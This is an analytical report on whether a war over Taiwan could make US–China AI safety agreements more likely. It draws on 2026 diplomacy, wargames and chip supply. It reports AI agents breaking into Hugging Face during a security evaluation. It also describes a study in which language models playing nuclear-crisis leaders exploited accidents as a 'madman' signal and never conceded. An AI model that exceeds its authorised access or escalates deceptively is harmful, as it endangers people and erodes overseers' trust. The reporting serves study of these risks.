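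It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate round by 5 December. They may count the Shenzhen conversation as the November exchange, or the round may be late. Neither government seems to have said that the incident channel is working.

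### How much of this came from fear of AI

The clearest evidence that fear helped the talks is that the September 2026 summit produced an agreement on AI and the October 2025 summit did not. Trump and Xi attended both, and both dealt with the trade truce, but Mythos came between the two summits. Bessent warned the banks about Mythos in April, announced the protocol in May and proposed the alert system in September. Before the Manhattan talks, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the Americans meant to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, which is close to what Bessent had warned the banks about.

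In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The break-in can't have started the talks, because Bessent had announced the protocol two months before. It may have made an incident channel look more useful, since a foreign government could mistake such an event for an attack. The heads of Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks on 23 September.

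Public alarm was also growing that month. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and another put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at 10%. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they were slowing AI development, and OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments could share warnings. So when Trump and Xi met, they had a frightening problem and a modest proposal that fitted it, as in Kingdon's account of policy windows. Ruhl had already proposed an incident hotline two years earlier.

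Trade was an equally important reason for the two governments to meet. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the September talks on AI took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was the eighth round of those consultations. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, along with China's suspension of some export controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments wanted to avoid another trade war, and the summit extended the truce by two months.

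Both leaders also needed results from the state visit. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) describes an extension that left tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions for later talks. The leaders could announce an AI channel without giving anything up. Trump had a similar reason to want an announcement in Shenzhen, where he arrived just after his party had lost control of Congress. However, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen names farm trade as the easy subject and AI as a contentious one. The two leaders could have kept to farm trade if they had wanted only something to announce.

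Fear explains the earlier steps less well. No particular AI accident preceded the Geneva talks or the Lima statement. Both came from a general effort to improve relations, although the rapid progress of chatbots since late 2022 had made governments more worried about AI. Governments that are getting along can evidently agree on human control of nuclear weapons without a scare.

Most plausibly, Mythos put AI back on the American agenda, and the summit schedule determined when the two sides agreed. Without Mythos, they would probably have reached a similar agreement after another incident or under another American president. Comparing only two summits can't establish much more than this, especially since AI also became much more capable in the eleven months between them.

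### Why the talks have not gone further

Trump has said fairly plainly that he doesn't want more AI guardrails. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His reason was that he wanted to preserve the American lead. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he also told reporters in Ireland that month.

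At the same summit, Xi spoke more favourably about safeguards, saying that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. China gives up little by saying this, and it appeals to other governments that China is trying to win over. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) connects the talks with Beijing's effort to attract the rest of the world with open-source AI. Neither leader has publicly offered to limit what his country's companies build.

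The two sides disagree most sharply over access to chips. Greer kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the September talks, although Beijing had wanted to reopen that subject most consistently. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, with new rules covering data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Fear of AI wasn't the only reason for the rules, because a spying scandal around Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had also increased the pressure for them.

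Washington had also just signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups around it, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

American concern about safety can therefore look to Beijing like another way to hold China back. China made much the same complaint in Geneva in 2024. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and expected tighter controls whatever happened in the talks. Bessent had said nearly the opposite in May, that American superiority made talks possible.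 If each government believes the other needs the talks more, each will wait for the other to make concessions.

Fear of powerful models can also strengthen the case for competition. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced his company's slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually overtake it and endanger American security. Mythos frightened officials partly because of what an enemy could do with such a model. Both governments want to keep it away from terrorists, but the same fear is also a reason to keep it away from China.

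Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The record so far supports her. The scares led to talks and a promise to warn each other, but the limits governments imposed were American ones on Chinese access to chips.

Beijing stopped talks on nuclear stability in 2024 because of trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan, but in November 2026 Xi still met Trump and discussed AI three days after the new chip controls. The relationship can apparently survive a dispute of that size, at least while both leaders want a trade deal, though a war would strain it far more.

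### AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Governments have so far responded to the use of AI in two current wars mainly by wanting more of it, which is some evidence that fighting with AI doesn't make them want to limit it.

Ukraine is the more hopeful example. Its forces use drones whose software can follow a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. In September 2025 Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that global rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In the same speech he said Ukraine would begin exporting its battle-tested weapons. He had good reasons for both, since a country fighting for survival can't give up an effective weapon unilaterally. Even so, his speech shows that a wartime leader can call for limits that would also bind his enemy.

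The governments with the most capable weapons have not acted on the call. Later in 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 countries supported, though it had voted for a similar resolution the year before. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China declined.

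The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of that month. In March the American commander in the region said his forces were using advanced AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. After a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, some members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had played a part. But the main official pressure was for fewer limits on the military's use of AI. Just before the war, the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

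The commander's words in March are close to what Bessent said in November. The Shenzhen pledge may therefore require the American military to do only what it says it already does. That would explain how Trump could accept it after his government had refused to endorse a similar principle in Spain. The experience of Iran, together with Mythos, may still have made both governments readier to say this to each other, though nobody involved seems to have given that reason.

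Both wars are weak guides to one over Taiwan. Neither is a war between the United States and China, and neither has yet produced an AI failure so serious that both sides had to admit it. But after four years of fighting in Ukraine, there is little sign that using AI in combat is enough by itself to make governments want binding limits.

### The baseline a war has to beat

In about two and a half years of peace, the two countries have made promises on some of the more modest forms of agreement and put shared testing practice on the agenda. A war would therefore make agreements more likely only if it led to more progress than continued peace would have.

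For the channel, suppose that *b* is the chance that it would be working five years from now without a war. Let *s* be the chance that it would survive a war, and *r* the chance that the two governments would restore it within those five years if the war cut it. The war makes a working channel more likely only if

s + (1 − s)r > b.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two governments have a 70% chance of having a channel without a war (*b*), and that the channel has a 20% chance of surviving one (*s*). A war then makes a channel more likely only if the chance of rebuilding a broken one (*r*) exceeds 62.5%. Even if the war made both governments fairly eager to rebuild it, with a 60% chance of success, they would be less likely to have a channel than if there had been no war.

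The result depends heavily on *b*, and 70% could easily be too high. Trump and Xi announced the channel in two short statements, which their successors could ignore. The trade truce that supports the relationship runs only until 10 January 2027. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), an analysis by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, lists the chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington as tests of the truce. Suppose the channel had only a 30% chance of working in five years' time without a war, and a 20% chance of surviving one. A war would then raise the chance of having a working channel if *r* exceeded 12.5%. People who think the present talks are mostly for show therefore have more reason to think a war could help.

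Another peacetime AI scare might do as much as a war to bring about a US–China agreement. Mythos came fourteen months after Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and five months after Mythos the two countries had an agreement on paper. Further incidents could raise the chance of agreement without a war, and the effect of a war would have to be measured against that higher chance.

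A war has more room to raise the odds of kinds of agreement that the two countries have not yet made. If a verified limit on frontier models has only a 3% chance in peacetime, even a small increase could double it. But such a limit needs inspectors, whom the two governments would be least willing to admit just after a war. A war would do less harm to the terms of easier agreements, but the two countries have already made most of those promises.

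The existing arrangements are also unlikely to survive a war over Taiwan. Treasury and trade officials have run the AI talks since September, under a mechanism for settling tariffs and exports. In a war, the two countries would probably freeze each other's assets and stop much of their trade within days, and the officials who know how to discuss AI with each other would have no reason to meet. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. At the end of 2026, the two governments had held perhaps two official exchanges on AI in two and a half years, too few to form a habit that could outlast a war.

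## How a Taiwan war might run and end, according to wargames

The number of people killed in a war and the way it ended would partly determine whether Washington and Beijing were more willing to agree on AI risk than if peace had continued. Wargames are the best available way to explore both. In a wargame, people play governments or commanders, choose their moves, and learn the results from rules, computer models or umpires.

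### What a wargame can show

Wargames are good at exposing practical problems. If the same ships run out of missiles in every run, a navy can buy more even if it doubts the rest of the game. Games also show how people reason under pressure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that much of their value comes from this, particularly when organisers run a game only once or twice.

Wargames are bad at giving odds, because their designers choose the starting situation and the rules. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024) compares Taiwan games held between 2016 and 2023 and finds results that range from a quick Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. The US and Taiwan became less likely to win the games over those years, presumably because China's forces were growing.

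A bigger problem for this question is that the players have not lost anyone and don't have to face voters or party rivals afterwards. Wargames are therefore a better guide to how many sailors would die than to how their countries would react.

### Invasion and blockade

The best-known public games come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of a game simulating a Chinese landing on Taiwan in 2026. In most runs, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the landing, and Taiwan kept its own government. But the defenders lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of personnel, and the war devastated Taiwan's economy. The report estimates that about 3,200 Americans would die in three weeks. Task & Purpose, a military news site,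 compared the American losses with those of twenty years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, where about 7,000 American service members died.

The designers left out nuclear weapons, as Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* points out. A later CSIS game included them. According to California Insider, its 15 runs produced five kinds of ending:

- a ceasefire after which the defeated Chinese troops went home
- a ceasefire that left China holding part of the island
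- the destruction of the Chinese force, with a Taiwanese promise not to declare independence
- no ceasefire at all
- a general nuclear war with hundreds of millions of casualties.

Mark Cancian, one of the designers, said that players used nuclear weapons when they thought they faced catastrophic defeat in the conventional fighting.

A blockade would also carry substantial losses and risks for Beijing, according to *Lights Out* (Cancian 2025), which reports on 26 games of a blockade in 2028. In 21 of the games, CSIS staff held each side at a fixed level of violence for 20 simulated weeks. The table gives the deaths at three of those levels, excluding deaths on land. The middle row is approximate because it is calculated from ratios in the report.

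| What China does | What the other side does | Deaths on the other side | Chinese deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks merchant ships with submarines and mines | Taiwan fights back without American forces | 2,256 | 206 |
| Openly attacks ships and their escorts at sea | American forces help to escort convoys | about 3,700 | about 2,700 |
| Strikes Taiwan and American bases | American forces strike the Chinese mainland | 20,529 | 13,515 |

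The scenario in the first row would leave the United States and China with few deaths to blame on each other. But Taiwan could not hold out alone for long. In wargaming, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships bound for the island, even when Taiwan's forces made their greatest effort and Washington resupplied them with munitions. Washington would then have to accept a Taiwanese surrender or join the fighting.

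In the other five games, teams of outside experts could escalate as they liked. Most teams responded to what they saw as escalation by escalating slightly themselves. Two games ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan, while in some of the others the teams found a way to limit the fighting. Even if the games were a random sample of possible blockades, two out of five would be consistent with a true rate of general war anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Nobody from China took part, and the organisers told the players to make the most effective moves rather than predict what the real governments would do.

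Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said at the event recorded in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that researchers had done too little work on blockades and even less on quarantines. That is unfortunate because a quarantine could closely resemble the Cuban missile crisis. The mildest CSIS games, in which the Chinese coast guard boards ships without opening fire, are close to a quarantine.

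### Games in which an AI weapon misfires

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a Vox article, Keating (2026) describes a wargame that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in Washington in autumn 2025. He and a group of political staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders in an imagined crisis in May 2026. The United States had announced new missiles for Taiwan, and both navies were crowding the waters around the island. A Chinese commander asked for permission to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of all his ships. The system had been 95% accurate in tests.

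Keating's group agreed, on the condition that a human give the final order to fire. In the next stage of the script, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some soldiers. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and intelligence suggested that Trump was close to declaring an alliance with the island. Every group that played kept a human in charge of firing, however dangerous the crisis became.

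This is mildly encouraging for a US–China agreement on human control of weapons, since players who already want that control would lose little by promising it. But the misfire didn't persuade them, because they had already chosen human control before it happened. The misfire also happened even though a human was supposed to approve each shot. A promise of human control might therefore fail to prevent the accident that both governments fear, for example if the officer in charge trusted a false warning from the system.

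An earlier Hoover game seems to be much the same with the sides reversed. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president. They told some teams that the AI system identified threats with 95–99% accuracy and told others 70–85%. They also varied how well the system's crew had trained. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations.

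In the second stage of that game, the president had used the system regardless of what the teams had advised, and it had killed Chinese militiamen. Some teams were then told that China was calling for calm and had pulled its boats back. Others were told that Xi had secretly said to his colleagues that the time was right to take Taiwan. These different accounts of China's response did change what the teams recommended. This fits with past accidents, where how governments behaved afterwards mattered a great deal.

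The game can't show whether a misfire makes people want an agreement on AI, because none of the responses it listed concerned the weapon itself. They ranged from an invasion and a military draft to diplomacy and economic incentives. A team that wanted both navies to switch off such weapons would have had to write that into its plan.

Researchers have also let AI models play the leaders. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through 21 nuclear crises between two invented superpowers. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident. Payne describes the models as having distinct strategic personalities, none of them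 conciliatory.

Such accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the opposing model couldn't tell them from deliberate attacks. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. GPT-5.2, for instance, wrote that an accident had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of these cases an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

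These results are weak evidence of what governments would do. The models are no longer among the most capable, and the instructions gave the leaders personalities, including one that was fond of risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, which responds to Payne's study and others, argues that no government is likely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. It says AI will add to the danger by speeding up arms races and combat and by making human miscalculation more likely.

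Even so, the "madman" reasoning could weaken an incident channel, because a leader has a reason not to explain an accident if he thinks it has made him look reckless in a way that helps him.

None of these games covers what happens after the war. The longest blockade games stop after 20 weeks and the free-play ones after three to five, while Payne's stop when one side wins or time runs out. The CSIS nuclear games produced ceasefire terms, but the players did not go on to govern under them. The games can help estimate what condition the two countries would be in when the fighting stopped, but predicting what they would then agree on requires other evidence.

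### Would losing the chip factories buy time?

The blockade games help show how quickly the world could lose Taiwan's chips. Aircraft could carry the materials chipmakers need, so the main limit is electricity. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and in every CSIS scenario its natural gas ran out in about ten days. Cancian assumes the government would protect chipmakers for as long as it could. If the island had 40% of its normal electricity, chipmakers would get 56% of their usual power. At 20%, they would get only 8%, and nearly all production would stop.

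If no ships got through at all, Taiwan would reach that point in about the ninth week. Larger fuel stocks and rationing would help, but chip output would still halve by week 12. Even a milder operation, a quarantine on energy, could halve the island's electricity within weeks and force its leaders to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers, according to a report by Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery described by Fox News. Bombing the power grid or the factories would do damage even faster.

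Some people might see this as good for AI safety. Without new chips, companies could not build many more data centres, so models would improve more slowly and governments would have longer to negotiate. Verification might also be easier, because inspectors would be tracking a fixed stock of chips rather than one that grew by millions every year.

However, the delay could be fairly short, because existing data centres would keep running and researchers would keep finding better methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new chips double the available computing power each year and that better methods triple what developers can do with each unit of it. Effective computing power would then grow sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years. If the supply of new chips stopped for two years, better methods alone would still produce a ninefold increase. If supply then returned to its old pace, developers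 would reach the 36-fold increase about nine months later than expected.

Nine months is less time than the two governments took to negotiate their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. A four-year halt would give them about a year and a half on the same assumptions, and more if finding better methods also requires a lot of new chips.

The loss could also hurt the United States more than China. Suppose that American companies have 100 units of computing power and add 100 a year with Taiwanese chips, while China has 20 and adds 15 a year with its own. After two years of peace, the United States would lead by 300 to 50, or six to one. If it could add only 10 units a year without Taiwan, it would lead by 120 to 50, or 2.4 to one. Washington would fear losing its lead, and Beijing would have a better chance of catching up. In Powell's model, a rapid shift like this makes promises harder to believe.

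If the war also stopped China's chipmaking, the lead would be 120 to 20, again six to one. An equal loss would therefore be better for talks than one that mostly hurt the United States. Equal losses seem unlikely in a mild blockade, because Beijing might let its own trade with Taiwan continue, as Cancian notes. Chinese factories would then keep receiving chips that other countries could not get, although American rules restrict the most advanced ones.

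Scarcity would make the remaining chips more valuable. Armed forces would want them for targeting and intelligence, probably leaving fewer for safety tests. Governments would also have more reason to hide their stocks, which would undo some of the advantage that scarcity gives inspectors.

The American research organisation RAND has modelled the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task as well as people. In the model, each side weighs the benefit of building AGI first against the risks, such as losing control of the system or setting off a war, when deciding whether to speed up. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would make it harder to speed up, but after a war both governments would probably value being first more.

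More time might not be safer. In a paper summarised in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to misjudge each other. If she is right, a chip shortage would prolong that period. On balance, the case that scarcity would intensify the race looks stronger for the first few years after a war, when each government would be most afraid of fighting the other again.

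### A blockade lifted by a deal

CSIS recommends that Washington and Taipei prepare offers in advance that would let Beijing declare victory and lift a blockade without winning any real concession. Xi could claim that his coast guard had enforced Chinese law, while an American president could point to the return of shipping. Both leaders who went through the crisis would have a fair chance of staying in office.

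Public anger would depend on how soon the deal came. After a few weeks of boardings it might be manageable, but after several convoy battles both governments would have to answer for thousands of deaths. Intact factories could start recovering once fuel and materials arrived, so neither country's position in AI would change much. The scare would give the United States and its allies another reason to build factories elsewhere, which over time would make Taiwan less important to the AI race.

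Neither side would welcome inspectors, but the deal would give them little more to hide than before. The main danger is that Beijing might conclude that blockades work and prepare another.

### A failed invasion

Cancian and Heginbotham warn that China's failure to take Taiwan might destabilise Communist Party rule. New leaders could blame the war on Xi and look for a settlement, as Vaynman's work on political upheaval suggests. But the party might survive by blaming the United States, which would make any agreement with Washington look like a second defeat. Although the United States would have won, grieving families would probably make concessions to China unpopular with Americans for years.

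Nuclear fear would probably also be greatest in this ending, because impending defeat led players to use nuclear weapons. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that AI could make the problem worse, because if it helped the United States win quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons straight away. Leaders on both sides who lived through that fear might become more cautious, as Cohen's theory predicts.

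Weeks of fighting on the island could put the chip factories out of action for years. American companies would have to rely on smaller supplies from elsewhere, while China would probably face even tighter restrictions on equipment. Beijing would have lost much of its fleet and would be tempted to replace the ships with cheaper autonomous weapons. It would also be very reluctant to let inspectors see how weak it was.

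American strikes on the mainland could also make China doubt that its nuclear forces would survive another war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear powers are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that they could retaliate after an attack. A defeated China might therefore automate more of its nuclear forces. That would give the United States more reason to want a Chinese promise to keep humans in control of those forces, but it would also make such a promise harder to believe.

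### A Chinese conquest

A conquest would probably make Xi secure at home and damage the American president, whether the United States had fought and lost or had stayed out. Candidates at the next election would compete to promise rearmament. Anger would be strongest in the United States and Japan, and Taiwanese exiles would help sustain it.

If China won, it would gain Taiwan's chip factories but might not be able to run them. They depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and Taiwanese engineers, many of whom might have fled. The United States and China would therefore both have fewer chips at first, although China might eventually get some of the factories working. Many Americans would see their remaining lead in AI as the best way to make up for the defeat and would oppose any limit on it. China might feel safer, but it would have little reason to open its data centres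 to a defeated rival.

In the long run, a full Chinese conquest of Taiwan would remove the main issue the United States and China might fight over. Neighbours that have settled their borders fight less, although Washington might refuse to recognise this settlement for decades. A ceasefire that left China holding part of the island, like the one in the CSIS games, would leave the dispute unresolved and put hostile armies next to each other on Taiwan. It might also make rules to prevent clashes more urgent.

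### A long unresolved war

The wargames are least helpful for understanding a long blockade, because the blockade games ended within five months and a real blockade might last for years. Both leaders would have staked their careers on holding out. More people would die each month, and the factories would stay idle or in ruins. The armies would get the remaining chips first, and each side would learn to fight with AI by using it against the other. Data centres would be military targets, so neither side would allow inspections.

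A painful stalemate might eventually lead the United States and China to negotiate, as happened with the two sides in El Salvador. They would first discuss prisoners, shipping and a ceasefire. AI could come up early only where it affected one of these subjects, for example in a rule that armed drones must not attack hospital ships.

### Which agreements each ending leaves open

The table shows what these arguments imply for the ladder of agreements. The entries are rough judgements about the first five years after the fighting stops or, for the long war, about the period while the fighting continues.

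| Agreement | Blockade lifted by a deal | Failed invasion | Chinese conquest | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert line | Likely to return within a year | Plausible, sooner under new Chinese leaders | Plausible after a freeze | Military contacts at most |
| Incident notification | Plausible, perhaps more so than without the crisis | Plausible for ships and drones | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
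| Human control over weapons | Likely as a statement | Possible, but hard to believe | Possible as a statement | Possible as a statement |
| Shared testing practice | Delayed | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Verified limits on frontier models | As remote as before | Very unlikely, unless new leaders badly need a settlement | Very unlikely | Almost impossible |

A deal to end a blockade is the only outcome with a reasonable prospect of making AI agreements more likely than continued peace would, and only on the lower rungs. The deal would have to come early. By the time American escorts were fighting their way through to Taiwan in the CSIS games, deaths were already comparable to those in the 1962 war between India and China, after which the two countries went three decades without an agreement on their border.

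## Which AI scare during the fighting would make agreement more likely

Both sides in a war over Taiwan would use AI heavily, and some of it would probably go wrong. A serious failure could change what Washington and Beijing were willing to sign afterwards. People who worry about AI call an AI event a "warning shot" if it falls short of catastrophe but could persuade people to act against a larger danger. They disagree about whether warning shots would work even in peacetime.

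### The debate over warning shots

Nate Soares, who wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts that they would respond well to an AI scare. His main evidence is their response to the covid pandemic. Some laboratories make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them, and scientists still argue over whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that even a small chance of a leak was a good reason to ban the riskiest experiments. Few researchers did this work and it had produced little, so a ban would have done almost no harm. Yet most of the research was still going on in August 2025. Limits on AI would be much harder to agree on, because large companies profit from it.

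The supplement also predicts that people would draw the wrong lesson from a clear disaster. A superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster they survived would probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Shocks mainly help people who already have a plan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who had long wanted to overthrow Iraq's government got their chance, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

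Soares's critics answer that covid is only one case. Governments and companies fixed the Y2K bug before 2000, the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse, and astronomers now track dangerous asteroids with public money. His defenders reply that controlling superintelligence would be harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

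Both sides mostly argue about drastic measures, such as a ban. Five months after Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents, which is much easier than stopping an industry. The covid example is therefore stronger evidence against limits on frontier models than against more modest agreements, such as accident warnings.

The Covid-19 pandemic is also a discouraging precedent for the United States and China, because a shared danger doesn't bring rivals together if they can't agree on its cause. The virus threatened both countries, but nobody could prove where it came from, and each government blamed the other. Donald Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan. By the time members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, the United States had stopped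 taking part.

People might also fail to recognise a warning shot. If an AI system running intensive-care machines killed several thousand patients, one hospital might blame a power cut, another a faulty update, and a family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people might have settled on another explanation. In wartime, the obvious one would be an enemy attack.

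### What war does to a warning shot

Writers on AI risk have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action. The last column of the table is a rough judgement about a war over Taiwan.

| Condition | What it requires | Probable effect of a war |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a fair chance of happening. | Helps, because armed forces would rush new systems into use. |
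| Timely | It comes early enough for people to act. | Unclear, because a war could speed up AI development or slow it down. |
| Visceral | People feel the harm. | Helps, unless censors hide it. |
| Sudden | The harm comes all at once. | Hurts, because people get used to daily losses. |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe. | Hurts, because people expect weapons to kill. |
| Attributed to AI | People can see that AI caused it. | Hurts, because secrecy and enemy action offer other explanations. |
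| Producing backlash | People turn against further AI development. | Hurts badly, because people turn against the enemy. |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready. | Depends on what officials prepared beforehand. |

The scare's effect on public backlash against AI matters most. In 2021 criminals hacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They locked only its billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. If Chinese AI caused similar disruption during a war, Americans would feel the harm just as strongly, but they would be angry with China, and few would ask whether companies should stop building such systems.

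Weapons that prove useful also increase support for the technology. Ukraine's military says robots have cut its casualties by up to 30% in some roles, and in April 2026 its forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. People who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers will probably want the military to use more of them.

However, some agreements don't need a backlash against AI. The eight conditions are those needed to restrain AI development, the most ambitious kind of agreement. An agreement to report accidents requires only that both governments believe accidents happen and that the other side might mistake one for an attack. People can believe this while still being enthusiastic about AI and furious with the enemy.

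### What else a wartime scare would need

For the lower rungs, five other questions seem more useful than whether people turn against AI.

An AI scare would make agreement more likely if it endangered both countries. If only one suffers, the other may be pleased. Harm from AI misuse can easily cross borders, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. But most battlefield failures hurt one side much more than the other.

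Whether an AI scare makes agreement more likely may depend partly on whether both governments find out in time. American and Chinese experts say in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Past calls between the two governments have taken much longer. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, nobody in China picked up the phone, and military officials from the two countries did not talk until about 24 hours later, Fortune (2023) reports. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University expects Chinese officials to stay silent until their top leaders decide on a response, which may take days.

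The side responsible might struggle to prove that the incident was an accident. It might have records of what the system did and what its operators ordered, but sharing them would reveal how the weapon works, and the enemy could suspect a forgery.

An AI scare would be more likely to lead to an agreement if it came near a ceasefire. In the first week of a war, both governments would be trying to win, and admitting a failure would help the enemy. Near the end they would already be negotiating, so they could add a rule about the weapon that had just misfired. They would also know whom to call, because they would have met recently.

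*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines how far different kinds of cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. A narrow remedy, such as a promise to report a runaway drone, does little of any of these, whereas teaching the enemy how to make its drones more reliable does all three.

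### Six scares compared

The table applies these questions to six scares that a war could produce. The grades are judgements, and the details of a real event could change any of them.

| Scare | Endangers both? | Both know in time? | Can someone show it was an accident? | Near a ceasefire? | Narrow remedy? | Rungs it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False AI warning that nearly triggers a nuclear strike | Yes | Only if the side that erred admits it or the other detects its alert | Fairly easily | Possibly | Yes | Alert line, notification, human control |
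| Autonomous weapons that hit a neutral ship or ignore a ceasefire | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, if they ignore one | Yes | Notification, human control |
| Machines on both sides that escalate against each other | Yes | They see the fighting but not its cause | With difficulty | Possibly | Yes | Alert line, human control |
| Malware that spreads back to its maker's country | Yes | Yes | Only that the spread was | By chance | Partly | Notification |
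| Loss of control of a frontier model that harms both | Yes | Perhaps too late | With difficulty | By chance | Only for the immediate harm | Notification, shared testing, possibly verified limits |
| Successful deliberate AI attack by the enemy | No | Yes | No | By chance | No | None at first |

A false nuclear warning has the best chance of making agreement more likely. Suppose a Chinese AI system combines radar and satellite data and reports incoming American missiles. Mobile launchers prepare to fire, and then an officer works out that the warning is wrong. Nobody has died because of the error, so neither side has a reason to avenge it. If American intelligence saw the launchers moving, leaders in both capitals would have expected nuclear war for some time, and Cohen thinks that experience makes leaders cautious. If it did not, Beijing might well keep the error secret, as Moscow did with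 Petrov's alarm. Beijing could also hesitate to admit the error because Washington might take the message as a nuclear threat.

Researchers have already proposed remedies. In *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the American think tank Brookings, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that neither country let AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes in the same publication that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons.

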